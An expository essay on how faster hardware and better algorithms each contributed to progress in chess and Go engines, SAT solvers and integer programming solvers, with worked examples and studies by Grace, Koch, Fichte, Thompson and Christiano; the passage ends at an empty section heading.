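# Hardware and Software Contributions to Progress in Chess, Go, SAT and Integer Programming Solvers

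## Game engines, solvers and the two sources of their progress

Chess and Go engines are programs that choose moves in those games. A SAT (satisfiability) solver looks for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula. An integer programming solver looks for the best plan within numerical limits when some quantities must be whole numbers. All four kinds of program have improved by several orders of magnitude, partly because computers got faster and partly because the programs got better.

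Chess, Go, SAT and integer programming have long performance records and clear measures of progress (a rating, a running time, a count of solved problems). Outsiders therefore use them to judge how far software can advance by insight alone. Grace (2013) gathered several of these records in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* to see how fast algorithms improve and how much of the improvement comes from large insights rather than later tinkering.

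### Four tasks, four large trees

Suppose White's queen can take a pawn guarded by a Black rook. By the usual count of material, the capture wins one point and the reply loses nine, so a chess program has to look at least one reply ahead to reject the capture. Most positions require looking much further ahead. Shannon (1950) estimated in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that a typical position has about 30 legal moves. That gives roughly 1,000 combinations of a White move and a Black reply, and about 10¹²⁰ possible games of 40 moves a side. A machine that examined all of these games at one per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

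In Go, two players place stones on a 19×19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. A player captures a group of stones by filling its last "liberty", or adjacent empty point. If a black group and a white group have hemmed each other in and each has four liberties left, whoever moves first wins the race to capture the other. If White has five liberties and Black four, Black loses the race even when moving first, and should normally play elsewhere. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn and games last about 150 turns, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰ lines of play. It also has no measure as convenient as the material count in chess, because all stones are alike and a group's value depends on whether it will survive.

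A guest list can illustrate SAT. At least one of Ann and Bob must come, Bob must come if Ann does, and Cal must come if Bob does. Inviting Bob and Cal satisfies all three conditions. With a fourth condition, that Bob and Cal cannot both come, no list works. Three guests allow only eight possible lists, few enough to check by hand, but 100 yes/no variables allow about 10³⁰ combinations.

A solver does not need to write out all eight lists. It can start by leaving Ann out. Then Bob has to come, so Cal has to come, which breaks the fourth condition. The solver backs up and invites Ann, but this also forces Bob in and leads to the same failure. These two branches show that no list meets all the conditions. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) describes this mixture of backtracking and forced deduction as the dominant complete method of the early 1990s. A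 complete method can also prove that no solution exists. The solvers that replaced it also record a new constraint after each dead end.

In the integer programming example, a firm has 10 million to spend on a depot (cost 8, return 13), a crane (cost 5, return 10) and a rail siding (cost 5, return 8). It can build each at most once, so the variables d, c and s are each 1 if the firm builds that item and 0 if it does not. The firm wants to maximise its total return, 13d + 10c + 8s, while keeping its total cost, 8d + 5c + 5s, at or below 10. The quantity to maximise is called the objective, and it is linear because it only adds up multiples of the variables. When some variables must be whole numbers and others can be fractions, the problem is a mixed-integer program, or MIP.

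Programs for chess, Go, SAT and integer programming all search a tree. The root is the starting position or the original problem, each branch is a choice, and the number of nodes multiplies with each level. A program can finish sooner by processing nodes faster or by visiting fewer of them. Faster hardware only speeds up the processing. Better software can do both, and its largest gains come from visiting fewer nodes.

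### Alpha-beta search

No chess program can follow most games to their end, so Shannon proposed stopping after a few moves and scoring the positions reached with an evaluation function. His example gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It takes off half a point for each badly placed pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtracts Black's total from White's. The king counts 200, more than everything else combined, to represent checkmate. Shannon called the weights for pawn structure and mobility rough estimates and offered the formula only as an illustration.

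He then drew a small tree in which White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and the evaluation function scores the nine resulting positions. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White. This leaves White with +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White should play the first. Minimax search takes the minimum over the opponent's replies and the maximum over one's own moves, level by level.

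Alpha-beta search returns the same move with less work. Suppose the program has scored all three replies to the move worth +1, and the first reply it scores to the next move is the one worth −7. White can get at most −7 from this move, which is worse than the +1 already available, so the program skips the other two replies. If it also scores the −6 reply to the last move first, it will have scored 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 positions instead of nine. The name comes from two bounds that the program passes down the tree: α, the score that the side to move is already guaranteed, and β, the score above which the opponent would have avoided the position by playing a different move earlier.

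The order matters a great deal. Had the program started with the −7 move, gone on to the −6 move and left the +1 move for last, it would have had to score all nine positions, because each move would have turned out better than the one before. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives the size of the smallest tree that alpha-beta can get away with, when the best move comes first at every node. With W moves per position and a depth of D plies (a ply is one move by one side), the number of final positions is

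W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets round D/2 up and down. For Shannon's tree, W = 3 and D = 2, which gives the 5 found above. For chess, with Marsland's figure of about 35 moves per position, a full search eight plies deep has to score 35⁸ positions, or about 2.25 trillion. The minimal tree has about 3 million.

Real engines can't identify the best move at every node without searching, so they use rules of thumb to order the moves and end up somewhere between these two numbers. One old rule is to try captures first, because the reply that refutes a bad move is often a capture.

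Searching deeper makes an engine stronger fairly directly. Marsland describes the horizon effect, a problem caused by limited depth. A program whose queen is under attack may give up four pawns in a row to block the attacker, because each block pushes the loss of the queen past the last ply the program examines. It then loses the queen anyway. Faster machines and better pruning both push this horizon back.

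### Branch and bound

Integer programming solvers prune their search trees by a related method, though they have no opponent. They first drop the whole-number requirement. This leaves a linear program (LP), called the LP relaxation, which is usually much easier to solve and which solvers use as an intermediate step.

In the budget example, the best solution to the relaxed problem is to buy the crane for 5 and spend the other 5 on five-eighths of a depot, for a return of 10 + 8.125 = 18.125. A depot can't be built in part, though. Rounding up to a whole depot breaks the budget, and rounding down to none leaves half the money unspent. But no whole-number plan can return more than 18.125, because every such plan is also allowed in the relaxed problem.

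The solver now branches on the depot:

- Without the depot, the relaxation buys the crane and the siding, for a return of 18. Both are whole, so this is a real plan.
- With the depot, 2 million remain. The relaxation spends them on two-fifths of a crane, for a return of 13 + 4 = 17.

Even the best conceivable plan with a depot returns less than the 18 already found, so the solver discards that entire branch. It has proved, with three nodes, that the crane and the siding are the best choice. In a problem with thousands of variables, discarding a branch near the root can eliminate millions of nodes. A tighter bound lets the solver discard branches earlier, so solvers add constraints called cutting planes to tighten it.

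*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compares old and new solvers on individual problems, called instances. On the instance bell5, the best solver of around 2001, running on a Pentium III, visited 687,056 nodes in 411 seconds. The best solver of 2020, on a modern desktop processor, visited 915 nodes in 0.03 seconds, which is 13,700 times faster. The search tree shrank by a factor of about 750, so the time per node fell by a factor of about 18, close to the twentyfold gain that Koch and colleagues measured for the machines alone. The per-node speedup seldom matches the hardware gain so closely. On another instance, air05, the new solver visited slightly more nodes than the old one and was still 209 times faster.

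### Ratings, speedups and doublings

Chess and Go programs play each other, and the usual yardstick is the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the stronger player's expected score, where a win counts 1 and a draw counts one half. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, from the handbook of the international chess federation, has a formula that closely approximates the official tables. For a rating difference of D points, the expected score is

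P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

With D = 200, the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or 0.316, and P is 1/1.316 = 0.76, so the stronger player should score 76 points in 100 games. The table FIDE (2023) approved for use from March 2024 also gives 0.76 at 200 points, but at 400 points it gives 0.92 where the formula gives 0.91. Only rating differences are meaningful, and only between players in the same pool, so two engines rated 3,000 on different lists may not be equally strong.

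Solvers have no opponents, so their developers compare running times. The speedup is the old time divided by the new time, so a solver that needs 3 seconds where its predecessor needed 60 has a speedup of 20. This ratio exists only if both programs finish. When the old one never does, people count solved instances instead.

A few very large values can dominate an average speedup. Koch and colleagues list nine instances, including bell5, with combined hardware and software speedups from 33 to 43,725. Their ordinary mean is about 6,840, and two instances account for nearly all of it. The geometric mean, which is the ninth root of the product of the nine numbers, is about 565. Koch and colleagues picked these nine for display, so neither figure is an estimate of general progress. Their own averages over larger sets use a "shifted" geometric mean, which normally means adding a constant to every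 value before taking the geometric mean and subtracting it afterward, to reduce the influence of very small values.

Speedups are often easier to think about as doublings. A speedup of 8 is three doublings, and a speedup of 1,000 is almost exactly ten. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the speedup. Speedups from hardware and software multiply, so their doublings add, and it makes sense to ask what share of the total each supplied.

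For chess, a further reason is that each doubling of speed adds about the same amount of Elo. Grace notes that going from 1,000 positions a second to 2,000 is worth about as much as going from one million to two million. The shape of the search tree helps explain this, because each extra ply multiplies the work by a roughly constant factor. In the minimal alpha-beta tree, that factor averages the square root of 35, or about 5.9, so each extra ply requires about 2.6 doublings of speed at any depth.

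### Old and new software on old and new machines

Here, hardware progress means the gain from running the same program on a newer machine, and software progress means the gain from running a newer program on the same machine. Two programs and two machines give four possible runs.

Koch and colleagues estimate that over about twenty years hardware made integer programming some 20 times faster and algorithms some 50 times faster. An imaginary instance that followed these averages exactly, and took 1,000 seconds at the start, would give these times:

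| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 1,000 seconds | 50 seconds |
| New software | 20 seconds | 1 second |

Each row shows a hardware gain of 20 for either program, and each column shows a software gain of 50 on either machine. Because the two gains are independent, they multiply, and 20 × 50 gives the full 1,000. In doublings, hardware supplied 4.3 and software 5.6 out of a total of 10, so software's share is about 57 percent. The share is calculated from doublings because they add up to the total gain. The raw factors of 20 and 50 do not, so comparing them directly would overstate software's share at 71 percent.

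The two sources may well not be independent. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta search saves a factor of about 600 on a chess tree four plies deep and about 750,000 on one eight plies deep, so it saves more on a machine fast enough to search deeper. The benefit of new hardware can also depend on the software. An old program written for a single processor core gains nothing from the other seven cores of a new machine. If the bottom right cell of the table held 0.2 seconds instead of 1, the extra factor of five would be an interaction, a gain that appears only when new software runs on new hardware.

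Testing old and new software on both old and new hardware is difficult, but Fichte and colleagues did it for SAT. They ran three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III and a 2019 computer with an Intel Xeon. They counted how many of 200 instances each solver finished with a limit of 900 seconds per instance. They mainly wanted to compare new software on the old machine with old software on the new machine, which they call a time leap challenge, after a thought experiment by Sebastian Stiller about integer programming. They warn that nobody can entirely separate the contributions of hardware and software, since programmers write for the features of the chips they have.

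Koch and colleagues could not fill the bottom left cell, new software on the old machine, because modern 64-bit solvers do not run on the old 32-bit computers. They therefore compared old and new software only on the new machine, and measured hardware separately by running one old solver on both machines. On 33 linear programs the new machine was 21 times faster on average, with speedups ranging from 16 to nearly 47 times across instances.

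Where even less data is available, Grace subtracts an estimate of hardware's contribution from the total improvement and attributes the remainder to software. This is workable, but the remainder also includes any interaction between hardware and software, and any error in the hardware estimate.

All of these comparisons concern running compute, the computing that a finished program uses to choose a move or solve an instance. None of the four cells includes development compute, which people use to find, tune, train and test a change before it goes into the program. A comparison on a fixed machine therefore attributes a gain to software whether it came from an idea worked out on paper or from evaluation weights derived from millions of automated games.

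The number of games needed to test a software improvement varies widely. Mathematicians can prove that alpha-beta search returns the minimax value, so developers don't need to play any games to confirm that it is correct. By contrast, a small adjustment to an evaluation function might be worth 5 Elo points. By the Elo formula, that raises the expected score against the previous version from 0.500 to about 0.507. If every game ended in a win or a loss, developers would need about 19,000 games for that difference to reach twice its standard error. Draws reduce the number, but it stays in the thousands.

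## Three views of what drove the progress

Everyone agrees that both computers and programs got better, but not on how much each mattered or whether either depended on the other. The software-led view is that better algorithms contributed at least as much as faster machines and came mainly from ideas. The hardware-led view is that growth in computing power accounted for most of the progress, and software mainly made use of it. The compute-dependent view is that the software gains were real, but people needed growing computing power to find them, test them or make them worth using.

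### The software-led view

The best-known example comes from Martin Grötschel, a Berlin mathematician who works on optimisation. He describes a production-planning linear program that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute, which is about 43 million times faster. Grötschel attributes a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms. That is 10 doublings from hardware and 15.4 from software, so software accounts for about 61 percent of the doublings. The algorithms alone doubled in speed roughly every year.

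The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology cited this example in a 2010 report, along with Grötschel's estimate that algorithms for mixed-integer programming became about 30,000 times faster between 1991 and 2008. The council claimed that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, count this among several "bold claims" about the pace of algorithmic progress.

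The production-planning figure describes a single model, though, and Grace thinks Grötschel very likely chose that model for its large speedup. Her SAT records show how much such a choice can matter. In the SAT competitions of 2007 to 2011, solvers improved by 5 to 15 percent a year, depending on the type of problem. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, picked some instances in hindsight to illustrate how fast solvers had progressed. The solving time for one fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001. The periods differ and his hardware is unclear, but much of the gap between the two rates probably comes from picking the instances in hindsight.

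Robert Bixby, who helped create the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, has given broader figures for linear programming. Grace reports them as a factor of 3,300 from algorithms and 1,600 from hardware. The starting date is unclear, and the algorithms seem to have improved little after 2004. Bixby (2002) had "little doubt" that integer programming codes had improved even more than linear programming codes. Integer programming codes use every advance in linear programming and have their own, such as cutting planes and presolve, which simplifies a problem before the search begins. Bixby wrote that these two techniques alone often make an unsolvable model straightforward.

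Examples like these support the claim that the gains came from ideas. A mathematician can prove on paper that a cutting plane removes no whole-number solution. Ideas contributed an even larger share in one example from physics. Grace quotes a 2004 report on scientific simulation, which estimates that faster computers sped up simulations of certain magnetic materials by three orders of magnitude between 1970 and 1995, while theory and better algorithms added seven more. The report was apparently meant to win support for such simulations, which was a reason to pick impressive cases.

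Grace's own survey is more careful about selection, and its result is more modest. She looked at SAT, game playing, factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning, and found gains from algorithms "roughly fifty to one hundred percent as large" as those from hardware. That puts software's share of the total between a third and a half, so only the upper end of her range reaches the software-led view. For both chess and Go she puts hardware's share at around half, though she calls the chess estimates very noisy. She also found that improvement tends to be incremental and fairly smooth from year to year, which is not what one would expect if a few big ideas had produced most of the gains.

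Most algorithms have not improved as much as linear programming solvers. In a research brief, Thompson and Sherry (2021) describe a review of 57 textbooks and nearly 1,140 research papers. About half of all algorithm families (groups of algorithms for the same problem) had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved so much that people could use them in new ways. Algorithms improved more slowly than hardware on moderately large problems but faster on sufficiently large ones. A large speedup on a large model is therefore a poor guide to how much algorithms in general have improved.

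### The hardware-led view

The obvious example is Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. It had 480 specialised chess processors and examined about 200 million positions a second. When its designers worked out how much hardware they would need, they assumed making the machine ten times faster would add 200 Elo points.

Some writers on computer chess have credited software with almost none of the progress. Grace describes a 1991 argument by David Levy and Monty Newborn, who observed that between 1978 and 1989 the ratings of the best programs rose 200 points for each extra ply of search that faster hardware allowed. They took this as evidence that a ply is worth 200 points. If so, software contributed roughly nothing in those eleven years, which Grace finds implausible. Earlier experiments also suggested that extra plies were already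 worth less at the level these programs had reached.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that in the long run, general methods that can exploit growing computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, many researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, but deep search on special hardware beat their methods. About twenty years later, search and learning from self-play did the same in Go. Algorithms still matter in Sutton's view, since search and learning are themselves algorithms, but the most successful ones keep improving as computers get faster.

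The most detailed statistical case comes from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. (This is the same Neil Thompson who studied algorithm families with Sherry.) They collected ratings and computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and for Go programs from 1990 onward, and fitted a straight line for each game:

Elo = a + b × log₁₀(computing power).

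The slope b is the number of Elo points associated with a tenfold increase in computing power, which is measured in positions examined per second for chess and arithmetic operations per second for Go. Computing power's share of the progress is taken to be R², the fraction of the variation in ratings that the line accounts for. The last two rows of the table come from a second test, which uses changes in rating and computing power instead of their levels.

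| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Observations in the main regression | 31 | 104 |
| Elo per tenfold increase | 242 | 246 |
| R² | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Elo per tenfold increase, using changes | 93 | 209 |
| R², using changes | 0.03 | 0.24 |

On this interpretation, computing power explains 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings and about half in Go. The remaining 12 percent in chess is due to everything else, including algorithms that improved independently of computing power.

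However, computing power and software both improved steadily over time. R² measures how closely the ratings follow the regression line, which they can do whatever caused them to rise. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power in chess grew by 38 percent a year, or 0.14 on the logarithmic scale. Suppose that running a given program ten times faster adds 121 Elo points, so that hardware adds about 17 points a year, and that better software adds another 17. Ratings will then rise by 34 points for every 0.14 of computing power, and the regression will show a slope of about 242 and an R² of 1. Computing power would seem to account for the whole gain, although half of it came from software.

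Thompson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give two arguments for interpreting their results causally. First, people in these fields run experiments in which more computing produces better results. Second, the owners of these systems have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, which they would hardly have done if more computing didn't help. They concede that chess since 1997 may be an exception, because its machines have become cheaper and developers may have been less careful to check that extra computing helped.

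Both arguments show that computing power helps, which isn't in dispute, but not how much. Measuring that requires the gain from faster hardware with the software held fixed. The Deep Blue team's planning figure of 200 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power is closer to this. At 0.14 tenfold increases a year, it yields 28 points a year, about three-quarters of the 37.6 by which Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs improved. This is still a strong result for hardware, but it assumes that the 200-point figure held for six decades.

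The test based on changes deals with the shared trend more directly, because a steady rise in both series no longer produces a correlation. The Go result mostly holds up. The chess slope falls from 242 to 93, with a standard error of 55, so it is less than two standard errors from zero. Thompson and colleagues point out that the test is demanding because it misses any benefit from new hardware that programmers take a while to achieve. That is fair, but the 88 percent figure still depends on the regression that the shared trend can distort.

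Another weakness of the chess measure is that it counts gains from more efficient code as computing power. Programmers can raise the number of positions per second by improving their code, without buying a new machine. A fixed-hardware comparison would count this as software progress.

Thompson and colleagues also say that computing power's share implicitly includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". Grace's method instead leaves any interaction between hardware and software in software's share. Some of the disagreement between the first two views is therefore about which share should include the overlap.

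### The compute-dependent view

In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson asked why algorithms and hardware had improved at rates he put within a factor of two of each other. He found the similarity odd because huge companies develop hardware in a coordinated way and at great expense, while many small groups develop algorithms, mostly working on their own special problems and copying from each other.

Hanson considered several explanations for the progress in both hardware and algorithms. Many digital technologies have improved much more slowly, which counts against the idea that such technologies improve quickly because they lend themselves to formal reasoning. What he had heard from people in the two fields did not match the idea that better software tools help both, or that better algorithms are the unrecognized cause of progress in hardware. He preferred the explanation that better hardware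 leads to better algorithms. There may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of them hard to explore on the computers of the day. As machines get faster, people can try more of these ideas, and some turn out to work.

He later added a second route, in which people already know the better algorithm but their computers are too slow to handle problems large enough for it to help. Suppose one method needs n² steps to handle n items and another needs 1,000n. If a computer can do 10,000 steps in the time available, the first method handles 100 items and the second only 10, so nobody uses the second. On a computer 1,000 times faster, the first handles about 3,160 items and the second 10,000. Someone who compared the two methods on 10,000 items on the new computer would measure a tenfold software gain, even if the second method had been in textbooks for decades.

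The two routes imply different amounts of development compute. If people need hardware to explore ideas, progress uses compute before the finished program ever runs. If they need hardware only to make a known method worthwhile, discovering that method may have taken little compute, even though it wasn't worth using until hardware improved.

Improvement in serial hardware, which carries out one step at a time, had slowed, but improvement in parallel hardware, which carries out many steps at once, had not. If Hanson's explanation is right, progress in serial algorithms should therefore slow while progress in parallel algorithms keeps its pace. When limits on power consumption later slow parallel hardware too, progress in parallel algorithms should slow by a comparable amount. Hanson also concluded that governments should subsidise hardware research rather than algorithm research, and that self-improving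 algorithms are less likely to make huge gains.

This is puzzling only to the extent that the two rates are similar. Hanson relied on Grötschel's model, other striking cases and an early draft of Grace's survey, so the selection problem affects his question too. Thompson and Sherry's finding that about half of algorithm families barely improved is also a problem for his view. Everyone had access to faster computers, so faster computers alone can't have been enough to improve an algorithm. He could reply that some of those families had little room left for improvement.

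*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) turns the same issue into a measurable question. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, divides progress in chess engines into three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. He writes that the first two are easy to separate using public information, but the third is not. The third factor matters to him because he wants to know what would happen if people put far more effort into software, and gains from adapting to new machines can't continue without new machines.

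Christiano proposed two matches and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version of them. In one, the old engine plays on the hardware of its own time, and the experimenter measures how little computing the new engine needs to beat it. In the other, the new engine plays on modern hardware, and the experimenter measures how much computing the old engine needs to win. Christiano imagines that the new engine needs only 1 percent of the old engine's computing in the first match, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new engine's computing in the second. Software would then have improved by a factor of 100 at the level of play for which the old engine was built and by 10,000 at the modern level, with the extra factor of 100 due to adaptation.

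Christiano expects the first match to understate software progress somewhat, because few people still try to write the best possible engine for a 1990s computer. He also wanted to exclude opening books, endgame tables and learned rules of thumb if making them took more computing than people could afford at the time of the old engine. Otherwise a gain from a large computer would look like a gain from human research.

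Neural networks make this worry much bigger. One reader replied to Christiano that KataGo, an open-source Go program, reaches a strong amateur rank on a single processor core while evaluating just one line of play per move, and that older programs can't reach this rank even on large clusters. This is an enormous software gain when the programs are compared on the same hardware. But the reader attributed the gain mainly to new hardware, which had made it practical to train the networks, and thought the underlying algorithms were comparatively old.

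### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. **How large are the shares?** Grace's range gives software a third to a half of the total, Grötschel's model gives it 61 percent, and the chess regression leaves at most 12 percent. Experiments that run old and new programs on the same machine, as Koch and colleagues and Fichte and colleagues did, avoid the problem of shared trends.
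2. **Did the gains come from a few ideas or from many small changes?** Bixby's account of cutting planes and presolve points to a few powerful techniques, and Grace's smooth curves point to steady accumulation. Both could be right, if developers took years to get the full benefit of each idea.
3. **How much development compute did the gains need?** The software-led view depends on cheap insight, meaning improvements that people found mainly by thinking. Even a very large software share would not establish this, because it takes no account of development compute.
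4. **Could more hardware have replaced the better software?** For Grötschel's model it could have in principle, but at the pace of 1988 to 2003 processors would have needed another 23 years to make up a factor of 43,000. If the claim about KataGo is right, some software gains are out of reach for any amount of hardware that people could realistically add to the older programs.
5. **Do these cases carry over to machine learning?** Christiano thinks that they are at least some evidence. If doubling the research effort had doubled performance in several other fields, he would expect something similar for neural networks. Another reader objected that chess is a misleading choice, because a problem with such a long and steady record is one that no single breakthrough ever solved.

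## Twenty years of SAT and integer programming on old and new machines

The time leap challenge for SAT and the comparison of linear and integer programming solvers by Koch and colleagues are the experiments that come closest to comparing old and new programs on both old and new machines. Each covers about twenty years.

### The time leap challenge

Fichte and colleagues needed problems that a solver from around 2000 could sometimes solve but that were not trivial for a solver from 2019. Instances from the early 1990s were too easy, since the modern solver Glucose finished almost all of them within a second. Many recent competition instances were too big for a computer from 1999. They chose a set of 200 instances that other researchers had sampled by difficulty from competitions in 2009 and 2012. Besides the 900-second limit, they set a memory limit of 512 MB, because PCs of around 2002 rarely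 had more. Both machines ran recent versions of Linux.

The results first came out in 2020. For a second version, in February 2021, the team replaced two of the old solvers and ran the new machine at 2.6 GHz instead of 3.0 GHz. The table gives the number of instances solved out of 200. The "virtual best" rows describe an imaginary solver that uses the fastest of the three real ones for each instance.

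| | 2020 version, old machine | 2020 version, new machine | 2021 version, old machine | 2021 version, new machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 | – | – |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 | – | – |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 | 43 | 96 |
| Jerusat (2003) | – | – | 38 | 71 |
| Forklift (2003) | – | – | 43 | 105 |
| **Old solvers, virtual best** | 87 | 124 | 53 | 134 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 | 105 | 188 |
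| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 | 72 | 187 |
| **New solvers, virtual best** | 124 | 198 | 124 | 198 |

In the 2020 version, the new solvers on the old machine solved 94 instances on average, and the old solvers on the new machine solved 80. The two virtual best solvers tied at 124. These results seemed to show a modest advantage for software.

However, nobody had checked the answers. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) calls the 2020 experiment "bogus" for this reason. On one instance that has no solution, zChaff reported within a tenth of a second that a solution existed, before it had made any decisions. Grasp gave the same wrong answer. When Biere's team repaired old solvers for their own tests, they traced many such errors to the code that reads the input. *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues,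 2023) explains that several solvers cut off long constraints without warning, so they worked on a different problem from the one in the file.

For the 2021 version, Fichte and colleagues did check the answers. They dropped Grasp because its input code was faulty and zChaff because it gave nine wrong answers. They added Forklift and Jerusat, tolerating one wrong answer from Jerusat. Grasp's 73 solved instances on the old machine were already suspicious because it had beaten two later solvers there. When Biere and colleagues ran their repaired copy of Grasp on 300 instances from the 2011 competition, it solved only 35, while siege solved 117.

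With correct answers, the gap almost disappeared, although Biere and colleagues had expected the new solvers to look much better. The reason was that Forklift was much stronger on the new machine than the solvers that had been removed. In the 2021 version, new solvers on the old machine average 92 and old solvers on the new machine average 91. The virtual best comparison now favours hardware, by 134 to 124.

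Twenty years of hardware progress and the software progress between the old and new solvers contributed about equally, at least on problems that take around 900 seconds. If each had made the solver faster by a similar factor, software would account for close to half of the doublings in speed. The comparison slightly favours hardware, because the two machines are twenty years apart but the solvers are only 13 to 16 years apart. In the 2021 version, the old solvers date from 2003 and the new ones from 2016 and 2019.

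### Reading the four cells together

The averages in the 2021 version make a simple four-cell table.

| Average solved, out of 200 | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 41 | 91 |
| New solvers | 92 | 186 |

Hardware alone adds about 50 instances to the old solvers, and software alone adds about 50 on the old machine. Together they add 145. Counts of solved instances can produce an excess like this extra 45 even when the two gains are completely independent, so it is not necessarily evidence of an interaction. Suppose hardware and software each make a solver 20 times faster, and an instance takes the old solver 30,000 seconds on the old machine. Either improvement alone cuts the time to 1,500 seconds, still over the 900-second limit. Both together cut it to 75 seconds, so the instance counts only in the bottom right cell even though the speedups just multiplied.

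Some other runs in the same experiment show more clearly that the benefit of new hardware depends on the software. Fichte and colleagues included solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style to represent different periods of SAT solving. His plain backtracking solver solved six instances on the 1999 machine and six on the 2019 machine. His solver with clause learning, which records a new constraint after each dead end, solved 30 on the older machine and 98 on the newer one. Two other solvers without the full set of modern techniques, sato and satz, each solved only two more instances on the newer machine.

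MapleSat19, the winner of the 2019 SAT Race, was about as good as Glucose and CaDiCaL on the new machine. On the old machine it solved only 72 instances, 28 fewer than CaDiCaL and 33 fewer than Glucose. MiniSat, a solver from 2008, solved 83 there. Fichte and colleagues say they have no good explanation. They found no sign that MapleSat19 had run out of memory. They suspect that its data structures rely on large caches (fast memory on the processor) and that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern machines. A 2019 version of Lingeling also did badly on the old machine, solving 67 instances, compared with 85 for its 2013 version.

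A slow computer does not always put MapleSat19 at a disadvantage, though. Johannes Kepler University's *Winners of the SAT Competition from 2002* reports that CaDiCaL solved more instances than MapleSat19 in the 2019 race, which MapleSat19 won on score. On the university's slower cluster, CaDiCaL solved fewer. MapleSat19's trouble on the Pentium III may therefore be due more to something particular to that machine, such as its cache, than to its low speed. If so, part of MapleSat19's advantage exists only on the kind of machine its developers used, which is an example of what Christiano calls adaptation to bigger computers.

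Adaptation also makes the experiment hard to repeat. Fichte and colleagues considered letting anyone enter a solver but decided against it, because developers would probably start optimising modern solvers for a 1999 computer, giving them an advantage that did not reflect actual progress. They also warn that their conclusions may not hold for other sets of instances, or for old solvers they failed to find. For example, every version of siege survives only as a binary, because the author retired and the source code seems to be lost.

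### The hardware factor in linear and integer programming

Koch and colleagues could not run new solvers on their old machine, so they estimated the hardware gain separately. They timed an old solver on 33 linear programs and also looked for code that had not changed in twenty years. They found it in the commercial solver CPLEX, in a routine for finding the cheapest way to send goods through a network. On 16 such problems, the 2000 and 2019 versions of the routine took exactly the same number of steps, so any difference in time between machines had to come from the machines themselves.

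Koch and colleagues list the timings in a set of slides. The old CPLEX averaged 1,146 seconds on the Pentium III and 55.6 seconds on the modern Intel i7, a 20.6-fold speedup. The new CPLEX took 55.8 seconds on the i7, so twenty years of better compilers made no measurable difference to this routine. One problem ran about 39 times faster on the new machine, but several others ran only 16 or 17 times faster.

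The factor of about 20 applies when the new machine is running nothing else. When the team kept the whole processor busy with a memory-intensive program, the average time rose to 121 seconds and the hardware factor fell to 9.5. All the cores of a modern processor share access to memory, so the gain for one program depends on what else is running.

### The software factors

To measure software progress, Koch and colleagues ran all the solvers on the i7. The old group consisted of CPLEX, Xpress and, for linear programs only, MOSEK, in versions from 2000 to 2003. The new group had recent versions of the same solvers, plus the newer Gurobi and, for linear programs, COPT. The team compared the virtual best of each group. In an earlier comparison, the leading commercial solvers had been about equally fast on average, but on single instances the fastest could be 1,000 times faster than the slowest.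 The result of comparing two individual solvers could therefore depend a lot on which instances suited them.

Each run had a 24-hour limit. Both groups finished 56 of the 60 linear programs and 105 of the 339 integer programs. The integer programs came from three editions of MIPLIB, a public library of test problems. The new group was essentially never slower. The speedups in the table are shifted geometric means over the instances that both groups finished.

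| | Linear programs | Integer programs |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware factor | 20 | 20 |
| Software factor | 9 | 50 |
| Combined factor | 180 | 1,000 |
| Doublings from hardware | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Doublings from software | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Software's share of doublings | 42% | 57% |

Over twenty years, a software factor of 50 for integer programs is about 22 percent a year, and a factor of 9 for linear programs is about 12 percent. With the hardware factor of 9.5 from the busy machine, software's share would be 63 percent for integer programs and 49 percent for linear programs. The split between hardware and software moves by six or seven points depending on how busy the new machine is.

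Several design choices probably make software look better than it was. The new solvers ran once on a single core and once on up to eight, and the faster run counted. The old ones used a single core, except that Xpress and MOSEK could run one of their methods for linear programs in parallel. Where only the new solvers could use the extra cores, the gain counted toward the software factor, even though it required a multicore processor. Developers had also spent years tuning their solvers on MIPLIB, especially the 2010 and 2017 editions. However, every solver used its default settings, and Koch and colleagues think that hand-tuning might have helped either group more, because the old defaults were probably worse but the new solvers have more settings to adjust.

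### Problems that the old solvers never finished

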